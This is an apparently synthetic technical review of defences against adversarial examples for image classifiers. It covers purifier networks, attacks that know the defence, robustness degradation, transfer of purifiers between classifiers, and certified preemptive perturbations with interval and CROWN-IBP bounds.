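But an attacker may not need the purifier's weights. MagNet, another 2017 defence, rejects suspicious pictures and passes the rest through an autoencoder picked at random from a secret set. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own and altered pictures to fool them. Those pictures also fooled MagNet 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had the classifier's weights and knew what kind of defence they faced, so Cha and colleagues' argument still has some force when an attacker has neither. NRP's better result against a copied purifier also suggests that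 this kind of attack doesn't always transfer to the real defence.

A good score against an oblivious attack is easy to get. Cha and colleagues blurred each ImageNet picture seven times, with no training, and a classifier reached 44.9% accuracy under oblivious PGD at 16/255. The blur works because the attacker's changes to neighbouring pixels average out to nearly zero. Such simple processing tends to fail once the attacker accounts for it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents on 60 web-shop pages, JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker unaware of it and 8.3% against an informed one.

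### When a purifier weakens a robust classifier

An ordinary classifier has almost no robustness to lose, so in these tests a purifier could at worst leave the final accuracy unchanged. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put purifiers in front of classifiers that were already robust. They trained APE-GAN's generator, HGD and a smaller version of NRP for CIFAR-10, and attacked each combined system with full knowledge of both the purifier and the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the classifiers, one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues and one by a variant called MART. The attack is PGD at 8/255.

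| Purifier | Mądry, clean | Mądry, attacked | MART, clean | MART, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 43.3 | 78.2 | 48.5 |
| APE-GAN | 82.5 | 27.4 | 78.3 | 34.3 |
| HGD | 82.6 | 7.9 | 77.7 | 11.0 |
| NRP | 82.4 | 13.7 | 78.0 | 21.3 |

Every purifier made the classifier less robust, and HGD removed about four fifths of the classifier's robust accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call this the *robustness degradation effect*. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a defender who checked only clean images would not have noticed the drop in robustness.

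The damage was just as clear on the classifier these purifiers had been trained to protect, a different model trained with TRADES, another variant of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, its accuracy was 44.1% alone, 16.4% with APE-GAN, 17.4% with HGD and 18.5% with NRP. Even these figures may be too high, because AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples. A version of PGD with a different loss lowered the accuracy with HGD to 12.7% at the same budget.

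Zhou and colleagues tested their own retrained versions of the purifiers and were promoting a competing method, so their exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The direction of the effect is more certain because it appeared with all three purifiers on all four robust classifiers they tried, and Gu and Rigazio had seen something similar with ordinary classifiers in 2014.

It may seem odd that adding a defence could remove robustness that was already there. The reason is that adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes up to a certain size at its own input. With a purifier in front, the attacker's budget applies to the purifier's input instead. A small change $\delta$ reaches the classifier as approximately

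$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx J_g(x)\,\delta ,$$

where the matrix $J_g(x)$ gives the response of each output pixel to each input pixel. If the purifier multiplies some pattern by 2.5, an attacker who spends 8/255 on that pattern delivers a change of 20/255 to a classifier that has only learned to withstand 8/255.

Zhou and colleagues blame the degradation partly on the training attacks, which target the frozen classifier and so never adapt to the purifier. The purifier learns to undo one fixed set of changes, but an informed attacker can choose others.

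They tested this by retraining APE-GAN and HGD on CIFAR-10 with attacks on the purifier and classifier together, updating the attacks as the purifier changed. They kept each purifier's original loss and used the same kind of PGD attack as before, so the main difference was the attack's target. In front of two robust classifiers, the retrained purifiers were clearly more accurate under informed attack than the originals, but the complete systems were still less robust than the classifiers alone.

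Zhou and colleagues attribute the rest of the damage to the purifier's own vulnerability. A purifier is a neural network, so an attacker can make it produce a bad picture just as they can make a classifier produce a wrong label. Zhou and colleagues found that purifying the attacked pictures raised their average L1 distance (based on absolute differences between pixels) from the clean originals from 7.51 to 18.68. These are probably average changes per brightness value on the 0-to-255 scale, since that would fit the attack budget of 8. If so, the purified pictures differed from the originals, on average, by more than twice as much as the classifier had been trained to withstand.

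The fall in accuracy shows that the attacker had steered the purifier's changes in a harmful direction. Greater distance from the original pictures doesn't prove this by itself, because HGD also increased that distance under oblivious attack, and the classifier still recovered.

The evidence for this second explanation is weaker than for the first. Training against attacks on both networks already makes the purifier more resistant to some attacks on itself, so the retraining test doesn't separate the two explanations. The remaining gap might also come from the losses, which Zhou and colleagues left unchanged. APE-GAN is trained to produce a picture that looks like the original, and HGD to produce one with similar features or scores, but neither loss directly penalises a wrong class under attack. Zhou and colleagues changed both the attacks and the loss in their own method, joint adversarial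 training based pre-processing (JATP).

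## How is a purifier trained against attacks on the whole system?

The early purifiers failed largely because their designers computed the training attacks against the classifier alone. The obvious repair is to aim those attacks at the purifier and the classifier together. Write $f_\theta$ for a finished classifier whose weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and $g_\phi$ for a purifier with adjustable weights $\phi$. The training objective is then

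$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

This differs from ordinary adversarial training in two places. The attacked picture passes through the purifier before it reaches the classifier, and the outer minimum covers only the purifier's weights. The worst $\delta$ now depends on $\phi$, so the attacks go out of date whenever the purifier changes. The defender has to compute new ones for every batch:

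1. Take a batch of labelled clean pictures and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Run PGD on the two networks as if they were one. Each round carries the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the purifier to the pixels.
3. Purify and classify the attacked pictures, and compute the training loss.
4. Carry the gradient of that loss back through the classifier to the purifier, and adjust $\phi$ while leaving $\theta$ alone.
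5. Go on to the next batch, with new attacks against the updated purifier.

Steps 2 and 4 both need gradients through the classifier, even though its weights never change. The defender therefore needs full access to the classifier, or to a similar one used in its place during training. With ten rounds of PGD, one update takes eleven gradient computations through both networks.

### An adversarially trained auto-encoder

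Li and colleagues trained an auto-encoder this way in 2019 and named it AdvAE. They found that the objective above could lower clean accuracy, so they added a second term, which penalises the purifier for altering clean pictures:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(g_\phi(x),x\big)\Big].$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between a clean picture and its purified version, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that difference. The experiments on handwritten digits use $\lambda = 0$, because clean accuracy stayed high without it. Those on CIFAR-10 use $\lambda = 1$ and a U-net, a type of auto-encoder that preserves detail and that Liao and colleagues had used before.

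AdvAE protected a digit classifier well against PGD attacks on the whole system, run for 40 rounds with a budget of 0.3. The classifier alone scored 99.6% on clean digits and 1.6% on attacked ones. With AdvAE in front, it scored 99.1% and 94.8%. HGD had given no protection in the same test. An adversarially trained version of the classifier did slightly better than AdvAE, with 99.5% and 97.2%.

Li and colleagues also tried an attack that searches for the smallest Euclidean change that fools the system, and AdvAE kept 82.7% accuracy on digits. They give no limit on the size of that change. An attacker who can redraw a 3 as an 8 should always succeed, so the 82.7% probably measures how often the search failed.

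The results on CIFAR-10 were much less flattering. Accuracies are in per cent:

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89.2 | 22.6 | 10.4 |
| Same classifier behind AdvAE | 63.5 | 50.8 | 43.6 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, no purifier | 71.1 | 52.1 | 48.2 |

FGSM had a budget of 8/255. PGD probably had the same budget, since it did more damage than FGSM to every system in the table. AdvAE made the classifier far more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 25.7 points, compared with 18.1 for adversarial training. An attacker who didn't know about AdvAE barely reduced accuracy, which stayed near 63%. Accuracy against an informed attacker matters most, and AdvAE's 43.6% is a real improvement on the purifiers whose accuracy fell to zero.

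These numbers come from single training runs, and the adversarially trained classifier is weak by later standards. The comparison is still informative because all three rows of the table start from the same classifier design.

### One larger classifier

A purifier followed by a classifier is one longer neural network, so training the purifier against attacks on the whole system is adversarial training of that network with the classifier's layers frozen.

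Write $R(\phi,\theta)$ for the adversarial risk of the combined system, and suppose that some setting of the purifier's weights copies the picture unchanged. Then

$$\min_{\phi,\theta'} R(\phi,\theta')\;\le\;\min_\phi R(\phi,\theta)\;\le\; R(\text{copy},\theta).$$

On the left, the defender can adjust all the weights, including the classifier's. The optimum can't be worse than with a frozen classifier, because the defender can leave the classifier unchanged. The right side is the risk of the classifier on its own. The best purifier can't do worse than that, because a purifier can simply copy the picture. Both inequalities apply to the best possible weights, which training may not find.

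In principle, freezing the classifier could reduce the system's accuracy very little, if the purifier is powerful enough and may change the picture freely. Suppose we pick one picture for each class that the frozen classifier labels correctly with high confidence, and the purifier identifies the class of an attacked picture and outputs the chosen picture for that class. The system is then right whenever the purifier is. But such a purifier is itself a robust classifier that outputs a picture instead of a label, so it would have to be trained like one and would lose clean accuracy like one. A purifier with a small perturbation budget can't replace the picture, so freezing the classifier may reduce accuracy more.

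Mądry and colleagues' geometric explanation for the loss of clean accuracy also applies here, because it does not depend on which layers bend the boundary between classes.

The best test of this argument comes from Cann, Colbert and Amer (2022), in *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors*. They trained a U-net purifier, which they call an RTFE, in front of an ordinary frozen classifier. They computed the attacks with PGD on the combined system, using the cross-entropy loss. The purifier's own loss compares two sets of class scores:

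$$L=\text{Huber}\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),\,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

In this formula $f_\theta$ stands for the scores before softmax. The Huber function grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme cases don't dominate the training. The target is what the frozen classifier computes from the clean picture without the purifier. Cann and colleagues found that this loss worked better than cross-entropy, but it means the attacker and the defender no longer optimise exactly the same quantity.

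They compared four systems built on the same classifier design, ResNet-18. The attack was 20-round PGD with full knowledge of the system, and the accuracies, in per cent, are averages over five runs:

| | CIFAR-10 clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier alone | 94.8 | 19.1 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 75.3 | 0.0 |
| Same classifier, frozen behind an RTFE | 75.9 | 69.4 | 62.8 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 17.7 |
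| Purifier and classifier trained together | 83.9 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
| Classifier adversarially trained, no purifier | 84.1 | 76.3 | 67.2 | 49.1 | 55.2 | 24.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the frozen system lost 18.9 points of clean accuracy, compared with 10.7 for adversarial training. It was also behind adversarial training at the smaller attack budgets, and level with it at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, it was only slightly behind on clean pictures but 6.5 points behind under attack. So training only a purifier still causes the usual loss of clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 that loss was clearly larger than with adversarial training, both in this experiment and in the one with AdvAE.

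Cann and colleagues attribute the RTFE's small lead at 8/255 to the extra capacity of the added network. This isn't very convincing, because the system trained as a whole has the same added network and scored lower than the classifier alone. A likelier reason is that the RTFE's different loss lowered accuracy on clean and weakly attacked pictures while raising it slightly at the largest budget. The row for joint training also reflects more than the effect of unfreezing the classifier, since it follows the method of Zhou and colleagues, which has its own loss and attack.

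The attacks look sound. Raising the number of rounds from 20 to 100, with five restarts, hardly lowered the RTFE's accuracy at 8/255. At 32/255, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. If the attacks had got stuck, accuracy would probably have been higher.

Freezing the classifier saves less computation than one might expect. Li and colleagues put the usual overhead of adversarial training at 10 to 30 times ordinary training, and training a purifier requires the same repeated attacks through an even longer network. Every picture also has to pass through the purifier when the system is in use. The defender does keep the original classifier, which works as before once the purifier is removed. The extra computation is worthwhile only if one purifier can protect several classifiers.

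### JATP and classifiers that are already robust

Zhou and colleagues found that earlier purifiers weakened robust classifiers (the robustness degradation effect), and they designed JATP to prevent this. They freeze an adversarially trained classifier and train a purifier in front of it.

Their training attack doesn't use the true label. It looks for the change that most disturbs the features inside the combined network:

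$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d\big(h_l(x+\delta),h_l(x)\big),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the output of an inner layer $l$ when picture $x$ enters the purifier. They chose a convolutional layer fairly deep in the classifier. Layers near the input respond to simple details, and layers near the output are too closely tied to the labels. The reason for avoiding labels is a problem called label leakage. An attack computed from the true label can leave a pattern that gives the label away, and a defence that learns to read this pattern will do badly against attacks that don't leave it.

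The next ingredient is an adversarial risk for the purifier. Let $h(x)$ be the class that the whole system predicts, and $\tilde x_i=x_i+\delta_i^*$ the attacked version of picture $x_i$. With $\mathbb{1}$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the risk over $N$ pictures is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[h(\tilde x_i)\neq y_i]+\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h(\tilde x_i)]\cdot\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big).$$

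The training objective counts one error for each attacked picture that the system misclassifies. It counts a second error if the system also misclassifies the clean picture and the attack changes its answer, which puts extra weight on difficult pictures.

Counts like these have no useful gradient, so Zhou and colleagues replaced them with smooth terms. Writing $p_k(x)$ for the system's probability for class $k$, the loss for one picture is

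$$-\ln p_y(\tilde x)-\ln\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\tilde x)\big)+5\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,d\big(h_l(\tilde x),h_l(x)\big)+3\,\|g_\phi(\tilde x)-x\|_2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises confidence in the most likely wrong class. If an attacked cat gets probabilities of 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for fox, these two terms are 3.00 and 2.30. The feature term penalises differences between the classifier's internal features for the attacked and clean pictures, and has more weight when the system is unsure about the clean one. The pixel term keeps the purified picture close to the clean original. Removing it mostly made JATP worse at protecting classifiers it had not been trained with. Removing both probability terms, or just the feature term, made the system much less robust.

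The purifier's training used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a classifier trained with TRADES. Under AutoAttack with full knowledge of the system, that classifier scored 44.1% alone and 43.3% behind JATP. The three earlier purifiers had left it with less than half of that. Zhou and colleagues then put the same JATP purifier in front of three other robust classifiers without further training. MMA in the table is another variant of adversarial training, and the attack is PGD on the whole system at 8/255:

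| Classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with JATP | Attacked, alone | Attacked, with JATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 82.4 | 83.7 | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| MMA | 82.9 | 83.1 | 43.6 | 41.7 |
| MART | 78.2 | 79.3 | 48.5 | 46.8 |

JATP repairs nearly all the damage that earlier purifiers did, but it adds no robustness. In each case it lowered robust accuracy by a little under two points and raised accuracy on clean pictures by about one point or less. A purifier that copied its input would have kept all of the robustness. Cann and colleagues object that if a method needs a robust classifier to begin with, the purifier is unnecessary, and these results seem to support them.

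In a variant, Zhou and colleagues trained the purifier and a classifier together, then used only the purifier with the three classifiers in the table. Each classifier's robust accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its score without the purifier. This could mean that the purifier was safer or that it had very little effect.

A test by Cann and colleagues supports the second reading. They put a jointly trained purifier in front of an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 94.2%, almost that of an undefended classifier, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.4%. When training can change both networks, the robustness apparently ends up in the classifier's weights, and the purifier is of little use without them. If an ordinary classifier is frozen during training, any robustness gained must come from the purifier. Cann and colleagues present their result as a failure of JATP in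 general, but they tested only joint training, and the main version of JATP keeps its classifier frozen.

### AToP: random damage and a generative purifier

Many purifiers start from a generative network trained on clean pictures to restore missing or noisy parts. This training includes no attacks and does not require the network to preserve the picture's class. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, damage each picture at random, restore it with a generative network and pass the result to a frozen classifier. The damage is meant to destroy the attacker's pattern from any kind of attack. Adversarial fine-tuning then trains the network to restore pictures so that the classifier labels them correctly.

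They tried three kinds of damage:

- *Hiding patches* removes about a quarter of the picture in small squares.
- *Noise and hiding* adds random Gaussian noise to the whole picture before removing the patches.
- *Full regeneration* repeats the noise and hiding with four masks that don't overlap, and keeps only the pixels that the network filled in. No pixel of the original reaches the classifier.

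With $t$ for the random damage, the loss for fine-tuning is

$$L=L_{\text{gen}}\big(x+\delta\big)+0.1\,\max_\delta\;\ell\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(t(x+\delta))),y\big).$$

$L_{\text{gen}}$ is the loss from the network's original training. In the main version, it combines a discriminator's output with the pixel distance between the restored picture and the input. Oddly, the input here is the attacked picture, so the pixel distance term rewards the network for reproducing the attack. Lin and colleagues accept this and rely on the classification term to keep the reproduced attack too weak to change the classifier's answer. They approximated the maximum with single-step FGSM, which takes much less compute than PGD.

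On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 94.8% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding AToP changed these scores to 89.1% on clean images and 71.2% under attack, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 86.8% and 49.0%. AToP also did far better against attacks it wasn't trained on. Under an attack that slightly shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their brightness, it scored 56.4%, while the adversarially trained classifier scored 4.8%.

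These are much better figures than those of AdvAE or the RTFE, on clean pictures as well as attacked ones. How much of this comes from adversarial fine-tuning? With a different classifier, WideResNet-28-10, the untuned generative network already reached 59.6% under AutoAttack, and fine-tuning raised this to 72.9%. A further test used PGD with averaging, where the attacker estimates each gradient from 20 random draws of the damage. The classifier was a ResNet-18 and the budget was a Euclidean length of 1:

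| Damage | Clean, untuned | Clean, fine-tuned | Attacked, untuned | Attacked, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding patches | 93.4 | 93.4 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Noise and hiding | 84.2 | 90.0 | 63.1 | 68.8 |
| Full regeneration | 76.0 | 80.0 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Fine-tuning helped in every row, but it added less than six points of robust accuracy to the best version. Most of the robustness was there before any adversarial training, and it depended heavily on the noise. Lin and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 pictures, so each of the higher figures has a margin of error of about four points.

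AToP has lower clean accuracy than the bare classifier, as is usual with adversarial training. It gains clean accuracy only relative to the system it starts from, whose noise had already destroyed useful detail. The classification loss trains the network to restore the parts that matter for the class.

Judging a purifier by eye can be misleading, as the results for full regeneration show. Lin and colleagues purified a clean picture and a copy attacked with FGSM, found the two results almost identical, and took this as confirmation that the attack was gone. Against averaged PGD, the same kind of damage gave one of the lower robust accuracies in the table.

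Training on a single-step attack also seems to have left the system vulnerable to multi-step attacks. With hidden patches and no noise, the fine-tuned system scored 92.0% under FGSM at 8/255 but 36.7% under 20-round PGD. The attacker in this test approximated the purifier as copying its input, so a more careful attack might lower these scores further.

AToP's training time depends on the generative network. Diffusion models, which restore a picture by removing noise over many steps, are popular as purifiers, but an exact attack gradient has to pass through every step. Lin and colleagues needed 62 seconds to generate 1,000 pictures and fine-tune their usual network on them. With a diffusion model, the same job took 144 minutes, about 140 times as long.

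There are ways around this. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, leave the diffusion model untouched and adversarially train a separate classifier, whose gradients steer the removal of noise. *ADBM* (2024) instead replaces the many steps with a single estimate during training. If $x_t$ is a noisy picture and $\epsilon_\phi$ the diffusion model's guess at the noise in it, the estimated clean picture is

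$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The attack looks for a change that makes the frozen classifier wrong about $\hat x_0$, so the gradient passes through the diffusion model once. Training then teaches the model to remove that change along with the noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a similar procedure, and adds that the classifier guiding the attack need not be the one that the purifier will protect.

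### Moving a purifier to another classifier

A separate purifier is appealing largely because a defender might train it once and use it with many classifiers. This nearly worked for digits. Li and colleagues trained AdvAE in front of one classifier and moved it to four others, then attacked each new combination with full knowledge of both networks. Robust accuracy under PGD was 94.8% with the original classifier and between 88% and 91% with three of the others. With the fourth, which had a very different design without convolutional layers, robust accuracy fell to 71.8% and clean accuracy to 79.7%.

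Transfer is harder with photographs. Cann and colleagues moved an RTFE for CIFAR-10 to a second ResNet-18 that differed from the first only in the random numbers used to start its training. Clean accuracy fell from 75.9% on the original classifier to 58.9%, and robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 49.9% to 37.7%. In front of MobileNetV2, a smaller design, the figures were 44.5% and 27.4%. The owner of a classifier that is right about 94% of the time would be unlikely to accept accuracy this low.

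The drop also suggests that the purifier's output is partly fitted to the quirks of the classifier it trained with, since images that plainly belong to the right class should work with any competent classifier. Cann and colleagues explain this with a distinction from Ilyas and colleagues and a reply by Nakkiran. Some weaknesses come from fragile patterns in the data, which most classifiers pick up, and others are faults of a single network. A purifier trained with one classifier can't separate the two, so some of what it learns only corrects faults that other classifiers don't have.

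The natural remedy is to train one purifier with several frozen classifiers and add up their losses. Li and colleagues trained AdvAE with three digit classifiers and tested it on the classifier without convolutional layers, which was not among the three. Its robust accuracy rose from 71.8% to 85.4%, and its clean accuracy from 79.7% to 95.0%. Cann and colleagues trained RTFEs with one to six classifiers and tested them on a classifier whose design differed from all six. Clean accuracy rose steadily with each added classifier, but robust accuracy stopped improving at about three. Each added classifier also increases the computation needed for the training attacks.

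An RTFE trained on CIFAR-100 and placed in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier kept clean accuracy at 88.4%, but robust accuracy was 52.7% at 2/255 and 5.8% at 8/255. These are the best of five runs, so a typical run would be somewhat worse.

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, report a purifier that transfers far better. Their Masked AutoEncoder Purifier, or MAEP, is not a diffusion model. During training it sees an attacked picture $x'$ with half of its small patches hidden, and has to restore the clean picture $x$. Let $M$ be 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, and let $\odot$ multiply pixel by pixel. The loss has one part for visible pixels and one for hidden ones:

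$$L=\|M\odot\big(x-g(M\odot x')\big)\|_1+\|(1-M)\odot\big(x-g(M\odot x')\big)\|_1=\|x-g(M\odot x')\|_1 .$$

The two parts add up to the plain pixel distance between the restored picture and the original. The classifier plays no part in this loss, so MAEP belongs with the early recipe, with random masking added. In use, nothing is hidden. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for AutoAttack at 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet:

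| Test pictures | Purifier trained on | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No purifier | 94.8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.6 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | No purifier | 81.7 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet | No purifier | 80.9 | 0 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 78.0 | 73.9 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 77.8 | 70.6 |

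A purifier trained on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures restored most of a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, while lowering its accuracy on clean pictures by three points. All the attacks were oblivious to the purifier, a setting that Chen and Lu defend as the practical one. The results therefore can't be compared with those for AdvAE, JATP or the RTFE, although no purifier trained against whole-system attacks has achieved similar figures.

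In the table's CIFAR-100 row, the protected classifier was right more often on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Chen and Lu suggest this happens because MAEP mainly learns to turn attacked pictures into clean ones. An attack computed from the true label pushes the picture away from that label, so a purifier that detects and reverses the push gains information about the right class, much as in label leakage. A clean picture contains no such information, and an attacker who knows about the purifier has no reason to provide it. Chen and Lu did not test an attack on MAEP and the classifier together, which is the kind of attack that defeated HGD.

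## Can a defensive perturbation come with a proof?

Even a purifier trained against attacks on the whole system may fail against a stronger attack. A defender who changes a picture before the attacker does has a better chance of ruling this out, because the attacker starts from a picture the defender chose. The defender can check every version the attacker could make from that picture before releasing it.

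People already alter pictures before publishing them, usually to make an unwanted system fail, such as one that recognizes faces. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys these methods. A robustifier has the opposite purpose, because it has to keep a classifier working.

### Searching for a picture that is hard to attack

Moon and colleagues turn their search for a nearby picture that withstands attack into an optimisation problem. Write $c(x)$ for the classifier's answer on the original picture $x$, $\epsilon_D$ for the defender's budget and $\epsilon$ for the attacker's. The altered picture $x_r$ should solve

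$$\min_{\|x_r-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_D}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x_r+\delta),\,c(x)\big).$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the defender adjusts the pixels of one picture instead of a network's weights. The search goes like this:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the defender's budget.
2. Run PGD from several random starting points around the current picture.
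3. Average the gradients of the resulting losses, and move the current picture in the direction that lowers the average loss.
4. Pull the picture back within the defender's budget, and repeat from step 2.

On CIFAR-10, with both budgets at 8/255, an adversarially trained classifier scored 51.7% under AutoAttack on the original images and 81.7% on the altered ones. On ImageNet at 4/255, altering the images in the same way raised the score from 27.5% to 47.1%.

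Moon and colleagues also trained classifiers for this use. Their training moves each picture to a nearby point with a low loss and runs the attack around that point. The original picture can lie close to the boundary between two classes, as long as there is a safer point nearby. On CIFAR-10, this gave 82.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 88.5% on clean pictures, compared with 86.7% on clean pictures for ordinary adversarial training.

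The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is even higher against attackers who know about the defence. It equals the clean accuracy, so no attack succeeded. This is because an informed attacker's success counts only if the final picture is within the perturbation budget of the original, which has been deleted. An attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong can ignore this rule and attack the altered picture directly, so the 81.7% is more informative.

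An attacker can also try to recover the original. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, apply the defence a second time, on the assumption that it will add roughly the same change again, and subtract that change. With $r$ for the defence, the estimate of the original is

$$\tilde x = x_r-\big(r(x_r)-x_r\big).$$

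Wang and colleagues tried this reversal on a shortened version of the method of Moon and colleagues. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the 74.0% the classifier scored with no preemptive defence. Accuracy with their own faster defence fell from 86.3% to 76.2%. The reversal requires the exact network the defender used to compute the perturbation, which Wang and colleagues consider unrealistic. But neither defence comes with a proof, so a better attack could lower any of these figures.

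### Carrying bounds through a network

Frosio and Kautz built their robustifier for A5 (Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks). A5 replaces the attack in the inner step with a calculation that covers every attack within the budget at once.

The simplest such calculation uses intervals. Take a picture with two pixels, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.4$, and an attacker's budget of 0.1. After any attack, $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $b$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the network's first layer computes $u=a-b$ and $v=a+b$ and replaces negative values with zero. The next layer subtracts the first result from the second:

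$$s=\max(v,0)-\max(u,0).$$

The difference $u$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so $\max(u,0)$ lies between 0 and 0.3. The sum $v$ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, so $s$ lies between $0.7-0.3=0.4$ and $1.1-0=1.1$. No attack within the budget can push $s$ outside these bounds, and finding them took about as much computation as running the network twice.

The bounds are wider than necessary. The lower bound combines the smallest $v$, which occurs at $a=0.4$, with the largest $u$, which occurs at $a=0.6$, and no picture has both values of $a$. The true range of $s$ is 0.6 to 1.0. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer, and the final bounds can be too wide to prove anything.

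A tighter method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the pixels. It encloses the bent function $\max(u,0)$ between two straight lines. For $u$ between −0.1 and 0.3,

$$u\;\le\;\max(u,0)\;\le\;0.75u+0.075 .$$

Putting these lines into the formula for $s$ and collecting the pixels gives

$$0.25a+1.75b-0.075\;\le\;s\;\le\;2b ,$$

so $s$ lies between 0.55 and 1.0. The upper bound is now exact and the lower one nearly so. Carrying lines through every layer is too expensive for large networks. Frosio and Kautz use a compromise called CROWN-IBP, which computes intervals for the inner layers and uses lines to bound the final scores.

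Every step in these calculations has a gradient, so a program can compute how changing the picture would move the bounds, and then change the picture to improve them.

### Margins and the worst-case cross-entropy

Suppose the bounds for a picture of a cat come out as follows. The attack can bring the cat score anywhere between 1 and 3, the dog score between 0 and 2, and the fox score between −2 and 0. The *margin* of the true class over a rival is the lowest possible score of the true class minus the highest possible score of the rival. With $y$ for the true class, $\underline{z}_y$ for its lower bound and $\overline{z}_j$ for the upper bound of rival $j$,

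$$m_j=\underline{z}_y-\overline{z}_j ,\qquad m_y=0 .$$

The margin over dog is $1-2=-1$, and the margin over fox is $1-0=1$. The bounds therefore rule out any attack that raises fox above cat, but not one that raises dog above cat.

Frosio and Kautz turn the margins into a loss by applying softmax to their negatives and taking the cross-entropy for the true class:

$$p_y=\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-m_k}},\qquad E=-\ln p_y=\ln\sum_k e^{-m_k}.$$

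The margins 0, −1 and 1 give $1+2.718+0.368=4.086$, so the true class gets a probability of 0.245 and the loss is 1.41. This is the *worst-case cross-entropy*. The real difference between the true class's score and a rival's never falls below the margin, so no attack within the budget can cause a higher loss. $E$ may overestimate the highest loss such an attack can cause, whereas the loss that PGD finds may underestimate it.

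Now suppose a defensive perturbation moves the picture so that cat scores between 2 and 3.5, dog between −1 and 0, and fox between −2.5 and −1. The margins become 0, 2 and 3:

| | Margin over dog | Margin over fox | Probability of cat | Worst-case loss | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1 | 1 | 0.245 | 1.41 | No |
| After | 2 | 3 | 0.844 | 0.17 | Yes |

A proof requires cat's margin over every rival to be positive, which guarantees that cat keeps the highest score under every allowed attack. A single negative margin prevents a proof, even if the loss has fallen a lot.

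A loss $E$ below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ guarantees a proof, because the rivals' terms then add up to less than 1 and every margin must be positive. A higher loss doesn't rule out a proof. With ten classes, a picture with a margin of 0.1 over every rival has a loss of 2.21 and still has one. Training to reduce $E$ therefore encourages proofs, although $E$ doesn't count them directly.

### From single pictures to a trained robustifier

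Frosio and Kautz use this loss in several versions of A5. A5/O works on one image at a time. It takes the true class and adjusts the perturbation by gradient steps until the worst-case loss is low. They say it has no practical use, since it needs the class that the classifier is meant to predict, but it gives a baseline for the other versions.

A5/R trains a robustifier in front of a frozen classifier. For each training picture, it computes the perturbation, the bounds around the altered picture and the worst-case loss, then adjusts the robustifier's weights. It never runs an attack, and it needs the true labels only during training.

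A5/RC starts with a robustifier trained this way, then trains it together with the classifier. This gives better results, but the owner has to replace the original classifier with the retrained one.

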